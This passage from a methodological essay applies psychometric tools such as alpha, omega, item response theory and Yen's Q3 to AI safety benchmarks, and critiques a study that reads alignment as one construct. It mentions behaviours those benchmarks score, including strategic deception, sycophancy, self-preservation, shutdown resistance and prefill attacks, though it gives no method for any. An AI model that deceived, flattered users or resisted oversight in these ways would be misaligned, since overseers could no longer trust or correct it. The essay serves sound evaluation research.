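Here $\lambda_{gi}$ is the loading of item $i$ on the general factor. The mixed battery has no general factor, so its omega hierarchical is 0. Adding the contributions of the group factors to the numerator gives omega total, a reliability coefficient, which is 0.91 for the same battery. The total score is highly reliable even though none of its variance comes from a factor shared by all 20 items.

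Zinbarg and colleagues discuss another coefficient, Revelle's beta, which is based on the split of a test that gives the lowest value. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 items into two halves of ten. Alpha averages over all these splits, including the one that puts every refusal item in one half and every honesty item in the other. The halves in that split don't covary, so beta is 0.

If the refusal and honesty items correlate at 0.2 instead of 0, alpha rises to 0.91. Omega hierarchical is 0.53 if the general factor affects both sets equally, so the common disposition accounts for only about half of the total-score variance despite the excellent alpha. The equal-effects assumption is needed because, with only two sets, the correlations alone can't show how strongly the general factor affects each one. Zinbarg and colleagues also note that a group factor needs at least three items, unless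 the analyst adds further assumptions. Many safety batteries have hundreds of prompts but few distinct groups, so the number of groups can be a real constraint.

Psychometricians disagree about which statistic to report. Sijtsma built three six-item tests with the same alpha, 0.53, and described each by its explained common variance, the share of the variance common to the items that one factor accounts for. Revelle and Zinbarg, in *Coefficients alpha, beta, omega and the glb*, recalculated the examples with omega hierarchical:

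| Structure of the six items | Alpha | Explained common variance | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated pairs | 0.53 | 33% | 0.05 |
| Two unrelated sets of three | 0.53 | 50% | 0.00 |
| One factor | 0.53 | 100% | 0.53 |

The 0.05 is an artefact of exploratory estimation. Revelle and Zinbarg obtained 0 with a confirmatory model, a value they find more compelling than 33% or 50% for a test with nothing common to all its items. But omega hierarchical isn't a pure index of unidimensionality either. The test in the last row has exactly one factor, yet its omega hierarchical is modest because the items are noisy.

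Revelle and Zinbarg therefore distinguish whether a test is unidimensional from how much of the total variance its general factor explains. That share can be large or small whether the general factor is the only one or there are narrower factors as well. They consider strict unidimensionality unrealistic for domains whose parts are related but distinct, and honesty may well be such a domain. Revelle and Condon's *Using unidim rather than omega in estimating undimensionality* later proposed an index specifically for unidimensionality. In their simulations and in data from 45 personality and ability measures, this index depended less on the number of items than the usual coefficients did.

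#### Item response theory

Most safety items are pass or fail, and a straight line is a poor description of a probability that must stay between 0 and 1. Item response theory (IRT) replaces it with a curve. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a respondent passes item $i$ is

$$P(x_i = 1 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the respondent's position on the underlying variable. The difficulty $b_i$ is the position at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination $a_i$ determines how steeply the chance rises around that point, and so plays much the same role as a loading. With $a_i = 1.5$ and $b_i = 0$, a model at $\theta = -1$ passes 18% of the time and a model at $\theta = 1$ passes 82% of the time.

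A two-dimensional version replaces $a_i(\theta - b_i)$ with $a_{i1}\theta_1 + a_{i2}\theta_2 + d_i$, where $d_i$ makes the item easier or harder. Fitting only the one-dimensional version doesn't test dimensionality, because the software would assign each model a single ability even on the mixed battery of refusal and honesty items. An analyst can test it by fitting both versions and checking whether the second dimension noticeably improves predictions, preferably of answers held out of the fitting.

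### The alignment benchmark with an alpha of 0.978

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) applied some of these tools to safety scores and concluded that alignment behaves as a unified construct. Their benchmark has 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, sabotage, privacy protection and resistance to shutdown. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing the finances of a subscription business that spends $150 to win each customer and earns back about $60. If the model objects, the user mentions a previous company and a famous start-up programme, and the model passes if it doesn't give in. A language model graded each conversation from 1 to 5.

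Petrova and Burden tested 24 models and averaged each model's grades for each of 37 behaviours. The mean pairwise correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and alpha was 0.978. They took that alpha to indicate that the behaviours "reliably measure a common construct".

Alpha gives no information here beyond the mean correlation. For 37 items with a mean correlation of 0.54, the standardised formula gives an alpha of 37 × 0.54 / (1 + 36 × 0.54), or 0.977, which matches the published figure up to rounding. With the same number of items, a mean correlation of just 0.2 would have been enough for an alpha of 0.90.

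The mean correlation itself is too high for two equal-sized, unrelated sets of behaviours, since half the pairs would then correlate at 0. But two moderately correlated dispositions could produce it. If behaviours correlated at 0.8 within each of two equal-sized sets and at 0.3 between them, the mean would still be 0.54 and alpha 0.98, although the two dispositions would correlate at only 0.38.

The component analysis is stronger evidence because it counts against a split like that. Two such sets would produce a second eigenvalue of about 9.4, but Petrova and Burden's second component explained only 7.8% of the variance, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 2.9. Their first eigenvalue was 22.28, or 60.2% of the variance, and it was the only one that exceeded the random threshold of 5.34 in their parallel analysis.

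They also appeal to the agreement among several indicators, which is less persuasive. A mean correlation of 0.54 among 37 items guarantees both a high alpha and a first component that explains at least 55% of the variance, so these three results are nearly the same finding. The component analysis adds only the small second eigenvalue.

Whether the second eigenvalue of 2.9 is small depends on the benchmark. The threshold of 5.34 comes from random data, which have no dominant first factor, so their variance is spread over all the components. In the alignment data, the first component takes 22.28 of the 37 units of variance and leaves 14.72 for the rest. Scaling the threshold down in the same proportion gives about 2.1, which the second eigenvalue exceeds. This adjustment is rough because the leftover variance is unevenly distributed across the behaviours, but a second dimension seems harder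 to rule out than the comparison of 22.28 with 5.34 implies.

The small sample adds to the uncertainty. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that having fewer models than behaviours rules out the standard checks of sample adequacy for factor analysis, and that the structure may not be stable. Their threshold of 5.34 results from having only 24 models, and a modest second factor could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small.

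The loadings also differ a good deal between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Mean score out of 5 | Gap between best and worst model | Loading on first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 2.96 | 3.68 | 0.96 |
| Sycophancy | 3.07 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Prefill attacks | 3.17 | 2.96 | 0.49 |
| Corrigibility | 4.60 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Evaluation awareness | 4.83 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Nearly all the models did well on corrigibility (here, accepting valid corrections) and evaluation awareness. These two measures may have low loadings simply because their scores varied too little to correlate strongly with other scores. The models differed widely on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of the model's answer, so a lack of variation can't explain why the first component accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in those scores. Resistance to these attacks may be partly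 a separate attribute.

Petrova and Burden found that self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading (−0.11), which they interpret as showing that better-aligned models are less self-preserving. But under their rubric, a model scores 5 on these scenarios for clearly supporting human oversight, so a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models support it slightly less. The data are too limited to support either interpretation. With 24 independent models, a correlation needs to be about 0.40 in either direction to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, and self-preservation's strongest negative correlation with another behaviour was −0.26. The safest conclusion is that these scenarios had no detectable relation to the other behaviours.

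Each behaviour score is also an average over roughly 24 scenarios, which cancels noise and raises correlations. If all the scenarios reflected one disposition equally, a correlation of about 0.05 between single scenarios would be enough for the averages to correlate at 0.54. The study is evidence that broad averages rise and fall together, but it doesn't show that any particular prompt is a good indicator of alignment.

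A strong general factor also doesn't show what the factor is. The highest correlation in the study, 0.94, was between deception, which Petrova and Burden classify under honesty, and boundary erosion, which they classify under non-manipulation. If behaviours in different categories are this closely related, an honesty score from the same benchmark may reflect something much broader than honesty. Capability is an obvious candidate, since the factor scores correlated at 0.72 with an index of general capability across 19 models, though Petrova and Burden note that this leaves nearly half of the variance unexplained. They also accept that the factor could be an artefact of developers applying similar training to many behaviours at once.

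They suggest that evaluators could save money by testing a few representative behaviours, and that a general score might predict untested ones. This is reasonable for behaviours such as strategic deception, given their high loadings. For self-preservation or prefill attacks, a general score would have predicted poorly, and an evaluator who skipped those scenarios would not have discovered this.

### How one disposition can produce a low alpha

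Low coefficients are also ambiguous. Sijtsma constructed seven perfectly unidimensional six-item tests that differed only in the strength of the correlations between items. At a correlation of 0.6, alpha was 0.90 and the first component explained 67% of the variance. At 0.04, alpha was 0.20 and the first component explained 20%, barely more than the 17% expected from six unrelated items. That last test still measures a single attribute, though weakly and with a lot of noise, but many researchers would conclude that it measures six.

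Alpha depends on the models in the sample as well as the items. Suppose ten honesty items each have a loading of 1 and an error variance of 1. Among models whose honesty has a variance of 1, the items correlate at 0.5 and alpha is 0.91. If developers then bring all their models close to the same high standard, so that the variance falls to one ninth, the same items correlate at 0.1 and alpha drops to 0.53. The disposition still causes the answers in the same way, but the models now differ too little in honesty for the items to correlate strongly.

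Saturated items, which are common in refusal datasets, are the extreme case because their scores don't vary and so can't correlate with scores on other items. Such an item may still be an excellent test of refusal that a badly trained model would fail, but the score table can't show this unless it includes such a model.

#### Pass rates limit correlations

Pass-or-fail scoring creates a further problem even when models differ. Suppose 95 of 100 models pass an easy item and 50 pass a hard one. The strongest possible agreement is that every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one. Even so, 45 models pass the easy item and fail the hard one, and the correlation is only 0.23. In general, if the pass rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with $p_1$ the lower, the correlation cannot exceed

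$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

In the invented table of six models, the certificate and deadline items correlate at 0.71, the highest value possible with pass rates of 67% and 50%.

This limit can make one disposition look like two. Suppose a battery has ten easy items with a pass rate of 95% and ten hard ones with a pass rate of 50%. Each item measures a continuous, normally distributed tendency to answer well, and a model passes when its tendency is above the item's threshold. Suppose also that a single disposition makes all 20 tendencies correlate with one another at 0.5. The pass-or-fail scores then correlate at about 0.33 between hard items, 0.20 between easy items and 0.17 between an easy and a hard item. The two largest eigenvalues are about 5.3 and 1.6, with the rest at 0.8 or below. In a large sample, parallel analysis would indicate two dimensions, and an analyst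 might mistake the second for a separate disposition.

Psychometricians call these spurious dimensions difficulty factors. Revelle and Zinbarg mention them as a reason a unidimensional scale can appear to have several factors, since a linear factor model fits badly when items have curved relations with the underlying variable. A safety battery that mixes blunt harmful requests with elaborate jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) would be an obvious place to look for them.

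#### What tetrachoric correlations and IRT repair

The tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly the continuous tendencies behind two pass-or-fail items correlate. It assumes that these tendencies are jointly normal and uses the counts of models that pass both items, only the first, only the second, or neither. In the example of easy and hard items, the tetrachoric correlation would recover 0.5 for every pair in a large enough sample, and the spurious second dimension would disappear.

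The two-parameter model deals with the same problem by estimating difficulty separately from discrimination. The two approaches are closely related. Sijtsma cites Lord and Novick's theorem that if one factor accounts for the correlations among normally distributed tendencies, dividing each tendency into pass and fail produces a two-parameter model. That model's curve comes from the normal distribution and has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve above.

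Neither method can recover information that the answers don't contain. An item that every model passes has no tetrachoric correlation with other items, and its difficulty and discrimination cannot be estimated from the data. Small samples can also produce extreme estimates. In the six-model table, no model passes the deadline item while failing the certificate item. Because one of the four counts is zero, the tetrachoric estimate goes to 1, a perfect correlation, on the basis of only six models. Zero counts would also be very common with 24 models and many items with pass rates near 95%, because only one or two models fail each item. The normality assumption may also be wrong, for instance if models either have a trained refusal for some topic or don't.

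#### Keying errors

A scoring mistake can make alpha negative. Sijtsma points out that this happens when the mean covariance between items is negative, usually because a researcher has scored positively and negatively worded items in the same direction. The same mistake can occur in a safety battery that combines harmful requests, which a model should decline, with harmless requests that look harmful, which it should answer. A script that awards a point for every refusal would score the harmless requests backwards.

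If four items correlate at 0.5 when scored correctly, alpha is 0.80. Scoring one of them backwards by mistake lowers both the mean correlation and alpha to 0. Scoring two backwards gives a mean correlation of −0.17 and an alpha of −1.33, which makes no sense as a reliability. In a principal component analysis, the error changes only the signs of the loadings. The eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 under any of these scorings, so the single dimension remains visible.

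An evaluator who finds a low alpha should therefore read the items with negative loadings, check how they were scored, and count the items on which the models' scores differ. If the scoring is right, the models' scores differ, and tetrachoric correlations in a large sample are still close to 0, the result counts against a common disposition.

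## What happens when answers to different items are not independent?

Correlations between items are evidence of a common disposition only if the items have no other reason to vary together. Prompts in a safety battery often have other reasons to vary together. Writers reuse scenarios, evaluation scripts put several questions in the same conversation, and a single judge model may grade everything.

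Psychometricians rule such reasons out by assuming local independence. Items are locally independent if, among respondents at the same position on the underlying variable, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of how AI benchmarks relate to one another, writes the condition as a product of probabilities:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_k \mid \xi) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \xi)$$

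Suppose several equally honest models receive two prompts, one to lie about a kettle's safety certificate and one to lie about a toaster's. If the models that pass the kettle prompt are also more likely to pass the toaster prompt, the two items are dependent. Honesty can't explain the link, because the models don't differ in honesty.

Dependence adds a term to the covariance of two items on a reflective scale:

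$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \lambda_i\,\lambda_j\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon_i, \varepsilon_j)$$

A score table gives only the sum of the two terms, and alpha counts all of it as true variance.

### Twenty prompts from five scenarios

Suppose an evaluator writes five honesty scenarios and four versions of each. The four versions of a scenario form an item family. Items correlate at 0.7 within a family and at 0.1 between families. Of the 190 pairs of items, 30 fall within a family, so the mean correlation is 0.19 and alpha is 0.83.

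The evaluator could also add up each family's four items and compute alpha from the five family scores. Each family score has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.7, or 12.4. Two family scores have a covariance of 16 × 0.1, or 1.6, so they correlate at only 0.13. Every model's total is the same as before, so the variance of the total is still 94, and alpha is 5/4 × (1 − 62/94), or 0.43.

| What goes into alpha | Alpha |
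|---|---|
| All 20 items | 0.83 |
| 19 items, after deleting any one | 0.82 |
| 16 items, after deleting any one family | 0.82 |
| Five family scores | 0.43 |
| One item from each family | 0.36 |

The family-level figure of 0.43 is also the share of the total score's variance that comes from whatever all five families have in common. Another 51% comes from things shared only by versions of the same scenario, and 6% is specific to single items. If those shared things are only wording and setting, about half of the variance in this "honesty score" is unrelated to honesty.

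Deleting items one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. Each item has an item-rest correlation of 0.40, mostly because of the other three versions of its scenario, which stay in the battery when the item is deleted. Writing more versions of each scenario doesn't help much either. Going from one version to four raises the family-level alpha only from 0.36 to 0.43, and reaching 0.83 would take about 33 scenarios.

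A principal component analysis would reveal the families, given enough respondents. The largest eigenvalue is 4.7, the next four are 2.7 each, and the other 15 are 0.3 each. But an analyst who didn't know how the evaluator had written the prompts might conclude that honesty has five components.

### Templates and answer keys

Families of related items often come from how people build test sets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) cites MGSM, which has the same questions translated into many languages, and reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. In safety batteries, a writer might fill one template with different products, or request the same harmful instructions both directly and inside a story. Items can also share what test developers call incidental content, such as names and settings that aren't supposed to matter. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item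 Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) treats this overlap as a possible cause of leftover correlations between items.

Some families of questions can't be identified by reading the questions alone. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 reasoning questions from the benchmark BBH. Its statistical model accounts for how well each language model does overall and how hard each question is. It then places language models and questions on a map, where a shorter distance between the two means a better chance of a correct answer than overall performance and difficulty would predict.

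On that map, the 250 questions of a task called Navigation split into the 145 whose correct answer was "No" and the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Similar groupings appeared across BBH. Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost from this pattern. Two models had totals only 14 questions apart, but removing the estimated effect from their scores moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking.

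Questions with different correct answers may also differ in content, so a preference for one word may not fully explain the grouping. In a separate experiment with 18 models, the grouping was stronger when the evaluator scored option labels such as A and B than when it scored the text of the options. An honesty battery of yes-or-no questions could show the same kind of grouping, even if every scenario were different.

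### Questions asked in one conversation

When a script asks several items in one conversation, the model's input for each new answer includes its earlier answers. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied how far behaviour persists in such conversations, which they built by following each existing test question with the most similar one not yet used. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, three open-weight models refused 90% of the time if they had refused the previous request and 33% of the time if they had complied with it. This gap of 57 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 between neighbouring answers.

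Much of that gap probably isn't carryover. The neighbouring requests were similar by design, and a model would tend to treat similar requests alike in separate conversations too. Simhi and colleagues ran a further test on one model, Llama-3.1-8B, in which they held the question fixed and compared the model's behaviour after different previous answers:

| Dataset | Behaviour | Rate if the previous answer showed it | Rate if it did not | Gap in points |
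|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal | 44% | 27% | 17 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | 17% | 12% | 5 |
| SycophancyEval, user is right | Sycophancy | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| SycophancyEval, user is wrong | Sycophancy | 89% | 76% | 13 |
| TriviaQA | Factual error | 70% | 68% | 3 |
| Natural Questions | Factual error | 29% | 26% | 3 |

Even these gaps may overstate carryover, because the previous answers weren't randomly assigned. The model always produced its most likely next word, so two conversations could reach the same question with different previous answers only if they had already differed earlier.

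A gap of 17 points would have a modest effect on alpha. Suppose 20 items correlate at 0.1, and carryover adds 0.17 to the correlation between neighbouring items and less the further apart items are. Alpha would rise from 0.69 to 0.73. If carryover added 0.57 between neighbours instead, alpha would reach 0.85.

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire, both with a fresh conversation for every question and with all the questions in a single conversation. Answers were usually more repeatable in the single conversation. When the researchers reordered the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo's scores matched across all three runs on 45% of items with fresh conversations and on 91% in a single one. But when they reworded the instructions, the same model was less repeatable in the single conversation. Keeping the conversation history also changed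 the models' personality profiles, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo.

Sandhan and colleagues also edited the conversation history, which gives clearer causal evidence than comparing unedited conversations. With the history unedited, the models chose the neutral option (c) on only two or three of 120 items. When the researchers changed every earlier answer to (c), the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

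The researchers regard the extra consistency as a benefit of context, since people's answers are consistent too. But it is a problem for anyone looking for a common disposition, because a model that copies its previous answers will look consistent whatever its disposition. All seven models are now old, and the questionnaire measured personality, so these figures are a poor guide to how much carryover a current model would show on a refusal battery. Newer models do respond to history in some way. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) compared replies to the same messages with and without earlier chat, for models including GPT-5.4, and found a median similarity of only 0.40 to 0.45. But that measure compares the meaning of whole replies, and two refusals with quite different explanations can still receive the same grade.

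### Follow-up turns that depend on the first reply

Some tests apply pressure only if the model resists at first. For example, a user asks for a lie and pushes harder if the model declines. If the evaluator scores the request and the follow-up as two items, the script itself creates a correlation between their scores.

Suppose 60% of models decline the first request, and half of those still decline under pressure in the follow-up. Models that gave in at once never reach the follow-up, and the evaluator scores them 0 on it. The pass rates are 60% and 30%, and the two items correlate at 0.53, the highest possible for those pass rates. The correlation would be this high even if resistance to pressure were unrelated to the tendency to decline.

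If the evaluator leaves the missing cells blank, only models that passed the first item have a score on the follow-up. The first item doesn't vary among those models, so its correlation with the follow-up is undefined. The evaluator can instead grade the whole exchange as one item, with 0 for giving in at once, 1 for giving in under pressure and 2 for holding out. The evaluator can also give every model the pressured version in a separate conversation, regardless of how it answered the first request.

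### One judge, the same mistake

A judge model's errors create dependence only if they affect some respondents more than others. A judge that is too lenient with every answer to one prompt makes that item easier for all models, which changes the item's pass rate but adds no covariance between items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that an IRT model with a minimum pass probability fitted better, by one standard criterion, on only one of eight benchmarks, HarmBench, and suggests this kind of leniency as a reason.

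Grading errors that depend on a model's style are more troublesome. Suppose a judge counts any answer that opens with an apology as a refusal, but only when the request concerns weapons. Among models that help with these requests, those that apologise first will pass every weapons item because their answers are counted as refusals, and the rest will fail. This mistake adds covariance among the weapons items. If the judge made it on every topic, it would add covariance across the whole battery.

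Judges make systematic errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which these errors depended on the position of a response and the wording of the judge's prompt. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their HarmBench scores inherit the biases of the two models that assigned them.

Judges tend to be wrong about the same answers, so each added judge contributes less new information. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judge models correlated at 0.39 on average, so the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model. At a correlation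 of 0.95, an unlimited number of votes carries about as much information as 1.05 independent votes. Mixing model families was not enough to make the errors independent when the judges shared a prompt.

These studies compare several judges on one item, but alpha is affected when one judge repeats an error across items. Their results make such repetition plausible, but the studies don't measure it.

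### When dependence lowers alpha

Dependence between answers can also make scores on different items differ. For example, a test might have ten scenarios, each with two yes-or-no questions asked in one conversation, where the honest answer is yes to one and no to the other. A model that tends to repeat its previous answer will usually get one right and one wrong.

Suppose a battery has ten scenarios with two items each. Items from different scenarios correlate at 0.1, and the two items in each scenario correlate at −0.3. Alpha for the 20 items is 0.63, compared with 0.69 if every pair correlated at 0.1. When the evaluator adds up the two answers in each scenario, the repetition errors largely cancel, and alpha for the ten scenario scores is 0.80. The item-level alpha in this battery understates how much of the total comes from a common disposition. A gap in either direction between item-level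 and scenario-level alpha is a sign of dependence.

### Yen's Q3

The evaluator may not know where the families are. The standard way to look for them is the Q3 statistic, which W. M. Yen introduced in 1984. The analyst fits an IRT model, subtracts the predicted chance of passing from each actual score, and correlates what is left over across respondents:

$$Q_{3,ij} = \mathrm{corr}\big(x_i - P_i(\hat\theta),\; x_j - P_j(\hat\theta)\big)$$

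If one underlying variable explains the answers, the leftovers should be nearly unrelated.

A simplified version predicts each item from the total score with a straight line. On the 20 honesty prompts, the leftover correlation is 0.61 for two versions of the same scenario and −0.18 for items from different scenarios. These correlations clearly show the families that item deletion missed. The average over all pairs is −0.05 rather than 0 because the total includes the items themselves, so the leftovers have to cancel out.

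Analysts often correct for this shift by subtracting the average, then inspect pairs above 0.2. The reporting checklist in *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) uses that rule, though *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) notes that researchers have used a wide range of thresholds. In the quantum computing test, one pair of questions had an adjusted value of 0.24 and another had −0.23. The researchers dismissed the negative pair partly because of its content and partly because of its sign. Content is a good reason to dismiss it, but real dependence can also produce a negative value, as the yes-or-no example above shows.

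#### Results for capability benchmarks

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, computed Q3 for five benchmarks, using between about 3,500 and 4,700 models for each:

| Benchmark | Mean Q3 | Pairs with adjusted Q3 above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
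| ARC (science) | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, and that the exceptions probably come from shared templates or topics. With thousands of models, an unrelated pair of items would hardly ever exceed 0.20 by chance, so the exceptions are likely to be real. TruthfulQA had the most exceptions, and it is the only one of the five benchmarks that safety researchers also use.

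A battery can have a low percentage of flagged pairs and still contain many near-duplicates, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. If a 400-prompt battery consisted entirely of families of four, every prompt would have three near-duplicates, but only 600 of the 79,800 pairs, or 0.75%, would fall within a family. By this measure, the battery would look as free of near-duplicates as WinoGrande. The near-duplicates would inflate alpha only slightly in this case. With the same correlations as before, alpha would be 0.98 for the items and 0.94 for the 100 family scores, because 100 different scenarios give a common disposition plenty of chances to show itself, while five scenarios give it too few. The number of families therefore matters more than the percentage of flagged pairs.

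#### Safety suites

Safety researchers have been slower to run this check. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted IRT models to eight safety benchmarks, assuming that answers within a benchmark depend on a single ability, and reports no Q3 values. Its sample of 192 AI models would be enough for a first check. If those models were independent of one another, only about 0.3% of unrelated item pairs would have a Q3 above 0.2 by chance.

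Related items are harder to identify with a smaller pool of models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used 77 models for HarmBench and 29 for SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. If the models were independent, about 4% of unrelated item pairs would have a correlation above 0.2 by chance with 77 models, and about 15% with 29. A fixed cutoff would therefore flag so many unrelated pairs that the real families of items would be hard to find.

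*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a better procedure for small samples to check an LLM judge's verdicts on the separate criteria of a grading rubric. For each pair of criteria, it estimates a response's quality from all the other criteria, so the pair doesn't affect the estimate. It then simulates data in which local independence holds exactly, analyzes them the same way, and sets the cutoff so that 5% of the simulated pairs exceed it. It also reports results separately for criteria with similar and dissimilar wording. An evaluator could do the same with a refusal battery, where an excess of flagged pairs among similarly worded prompts would suggest that shared templates or repeated judge errors were the cause.

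Q3 can't identify the cause of a leftover correlation, because a second disposition that the IRT model omits will also leave one. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies these methods to university grades, tested several of them on simulated data with two dimensions. A method that did not model the second dimension violated the Q3 criterion on an average of 124 out of 190 pairs of courses. To decide on the cause in an honesty battery, someone has to read the flagged prompts. If all the flagged pairs involve pressure from a user, honesty under pressure may be a separate disposition, but if they all involve kettles and toasters, the template is the likelier explanation.

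### Repairing a battery with families

The simplest repair, used in the worked example, is to score each family as a unit. Psychometricians call such a unit a testlet, and Wainer and Kiely argued for using them in 1987. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* merges any pair of courses that fails the Q3 check. Testlets need no extra data, but they discard the differences between items in a family, and they help only if the evaluator has found the families.

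A bifactor model keeps the items separate, and each item loads on a general factor and on a factor for its own family. In the 20-prompt example, the loadings would be 0.32 on the general factor and 0.77 on the family factor, and omega hierarchical would be 0.43, the same as the family-level alpha. A correlated-error model instead allows particular pairs of items to have a leftover covariance. *AI Cartography* describes choosing those pairs with the modification index, which tests whether adding a leftover covariance between two items would improve the model's fit. Both models have many quantities to estimate. With two dozen respondents, an analyst who kept adding covariances until the model fitted would mostly be fitting noise.

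Deleting a whole family of items, such as all those written from one template, is a useful check when families differ in size. Suppose eight of 20 items come from one template and correlate at 0.7, while all other pairs correlate at 0.1. Alpha is 0.82, and deleting any one of the eight lowers it only to 0.80. Deleting all eight lowers it to 0.57. Shortening the battery explains only part of that drop, because 12 items with the original mean correlation would have an alpha of 0.74. Much of the apparent consistency therefore came from the shared template.

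It is better to prevent conversation effects than to model them. Asking each item in a fresh conversation eliminates carryover and is easy to do for single-turn prompts. If the battery is meant to test behaviour over a long exchange, the evaluator can treat each conversation as one item. When the conversation has to continue, the evaluator can measure spillover. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) did this by inserting everyday requests, such as one for a recipe, into sessions about the model's psychology and recording whether themes from the session appeared in the answers.

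A second judge can help locate grading errors as well as outvote them. Suppose judges A and B both grade two similar items for every model. If A's grades on the first item correlate more strongly with A's grades on the second than with B's grades on the second, part of the correlation probably comes from the judge. This test misses mistakes that A and B share, so a sample of human grades would also help.

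### How many independent items are there?

Dependence also makes scores less precise than they seem. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, borrows a formula for this from the survey statistician Kish. If items come in groups of $m$ and correlate at $\rho$ within a group, the sampling variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent items by a factor called the design effect:

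$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

In the 20-prompt battery, two versions of one scenario still correlate at 0.67 among models with the same disposition. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.67, or about 3, so the 20 prompts provide as much information as about 6.7 independent ones. Family-level alpha reflects the same loss. A battery of 6.7 independent items with correlations of 0.1 would have an alpha of 0.43.

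For one model's score, evaluators can compute a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each family $c$ before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (x_i - \bar x)\Big)^2}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes the clustered standard error as a sliding scale. It matches the ordinary standard error if answers within a family of prompts are unrelated, and counts each family as one observation if they always agree. For example, a model that passes 280 of 400 prompts has an ordinary standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If the prompts form 100 families of four and the model passes or fails each family as a whole, the correct standard error is 4.6 points. Differences in difficulty between families also increase the standard error, because a new set of scenarios would vary in difficulty too.

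The software library *evalci* (2026) reaches a similar result by resampling. It draws whole families at random, with replacement, and measures how much the average varies between draws. It treats repeated answers to the same question in the same way, because rerunning a prompt doesn't add a new prompt to the sample.

Both methods need a reasonable number of families. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small. For small clustered tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own pass rate, and those rates vary around the tested model's overall rate. But with five scenarios, any method has only five observations for estimating how much scenarios differ. An evaluator who can run only 20 prompts would learn more from 20 scenarios with one prompt each than from five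 scenarios with four each.

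## Who counts as the respondent, and are models independent of one another?

The rows of a score table can also depend on one another, but an evaluator first has to decide what counts as a respondent and so gets a row. Alpha depends entirely on differences between respondents, so the same prompts and grading can give very different coefficients for different kinds of respondent.

| Each row is | What differs between rows | What a high alpha suggests |
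|---|---|---|
| A different model | Training, plus randomness in sampling the answers | Models that do well on some items do well on others |
| A repeated run of one model | Randomness, plus any setting that changes between runs | Something shifts many of the model's answers together from run to run |
| One model with a different persona | The instructions | The instructions shift many answers together |

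A developer comparing the honesty of two models needs a table in which each row is a model. Repeated runs and personas are much easier to collect, so it is tempting to use them as the rows instead.

### One model with an alpha of 0 and of 0.95

Suppose a model answers each of ten honesty items honestly with probability 0.9, and the evaluator asks every item in a separate conversation. A run consists of one answer to each item. Across runs, each item has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The answers within a run are independent, so the evaluator could swap the answers to item 3 between two runs and both runs would be equally valid. The covariances between items, and therefore alpha, are 0 apart from chance.

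This model is equally honest in every run, which most people would call stable. That stability makes alpha low, because the runs have no differences in honesty for the items to reflect.

Pooling these runs with an equal number from a second model, which answers honestly with probability 0.1, gives every item a pass rate of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The first model is 0.4 above the average on each item and the second is 0.4 below it, so every pair of items has a covariance of 0.4², or 0.16. The correlation between items is 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64, and alpha is 10 × 0.64 / (1 + 9 × 0.64), or 0.95.

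Nothing about the first model has changed. Its alpha depends on the model that the evaluator happens to pair it with:

| Second model's chance of an honest answer | Correlation between items | Alpha for the pooled runs |
|---|---|---|
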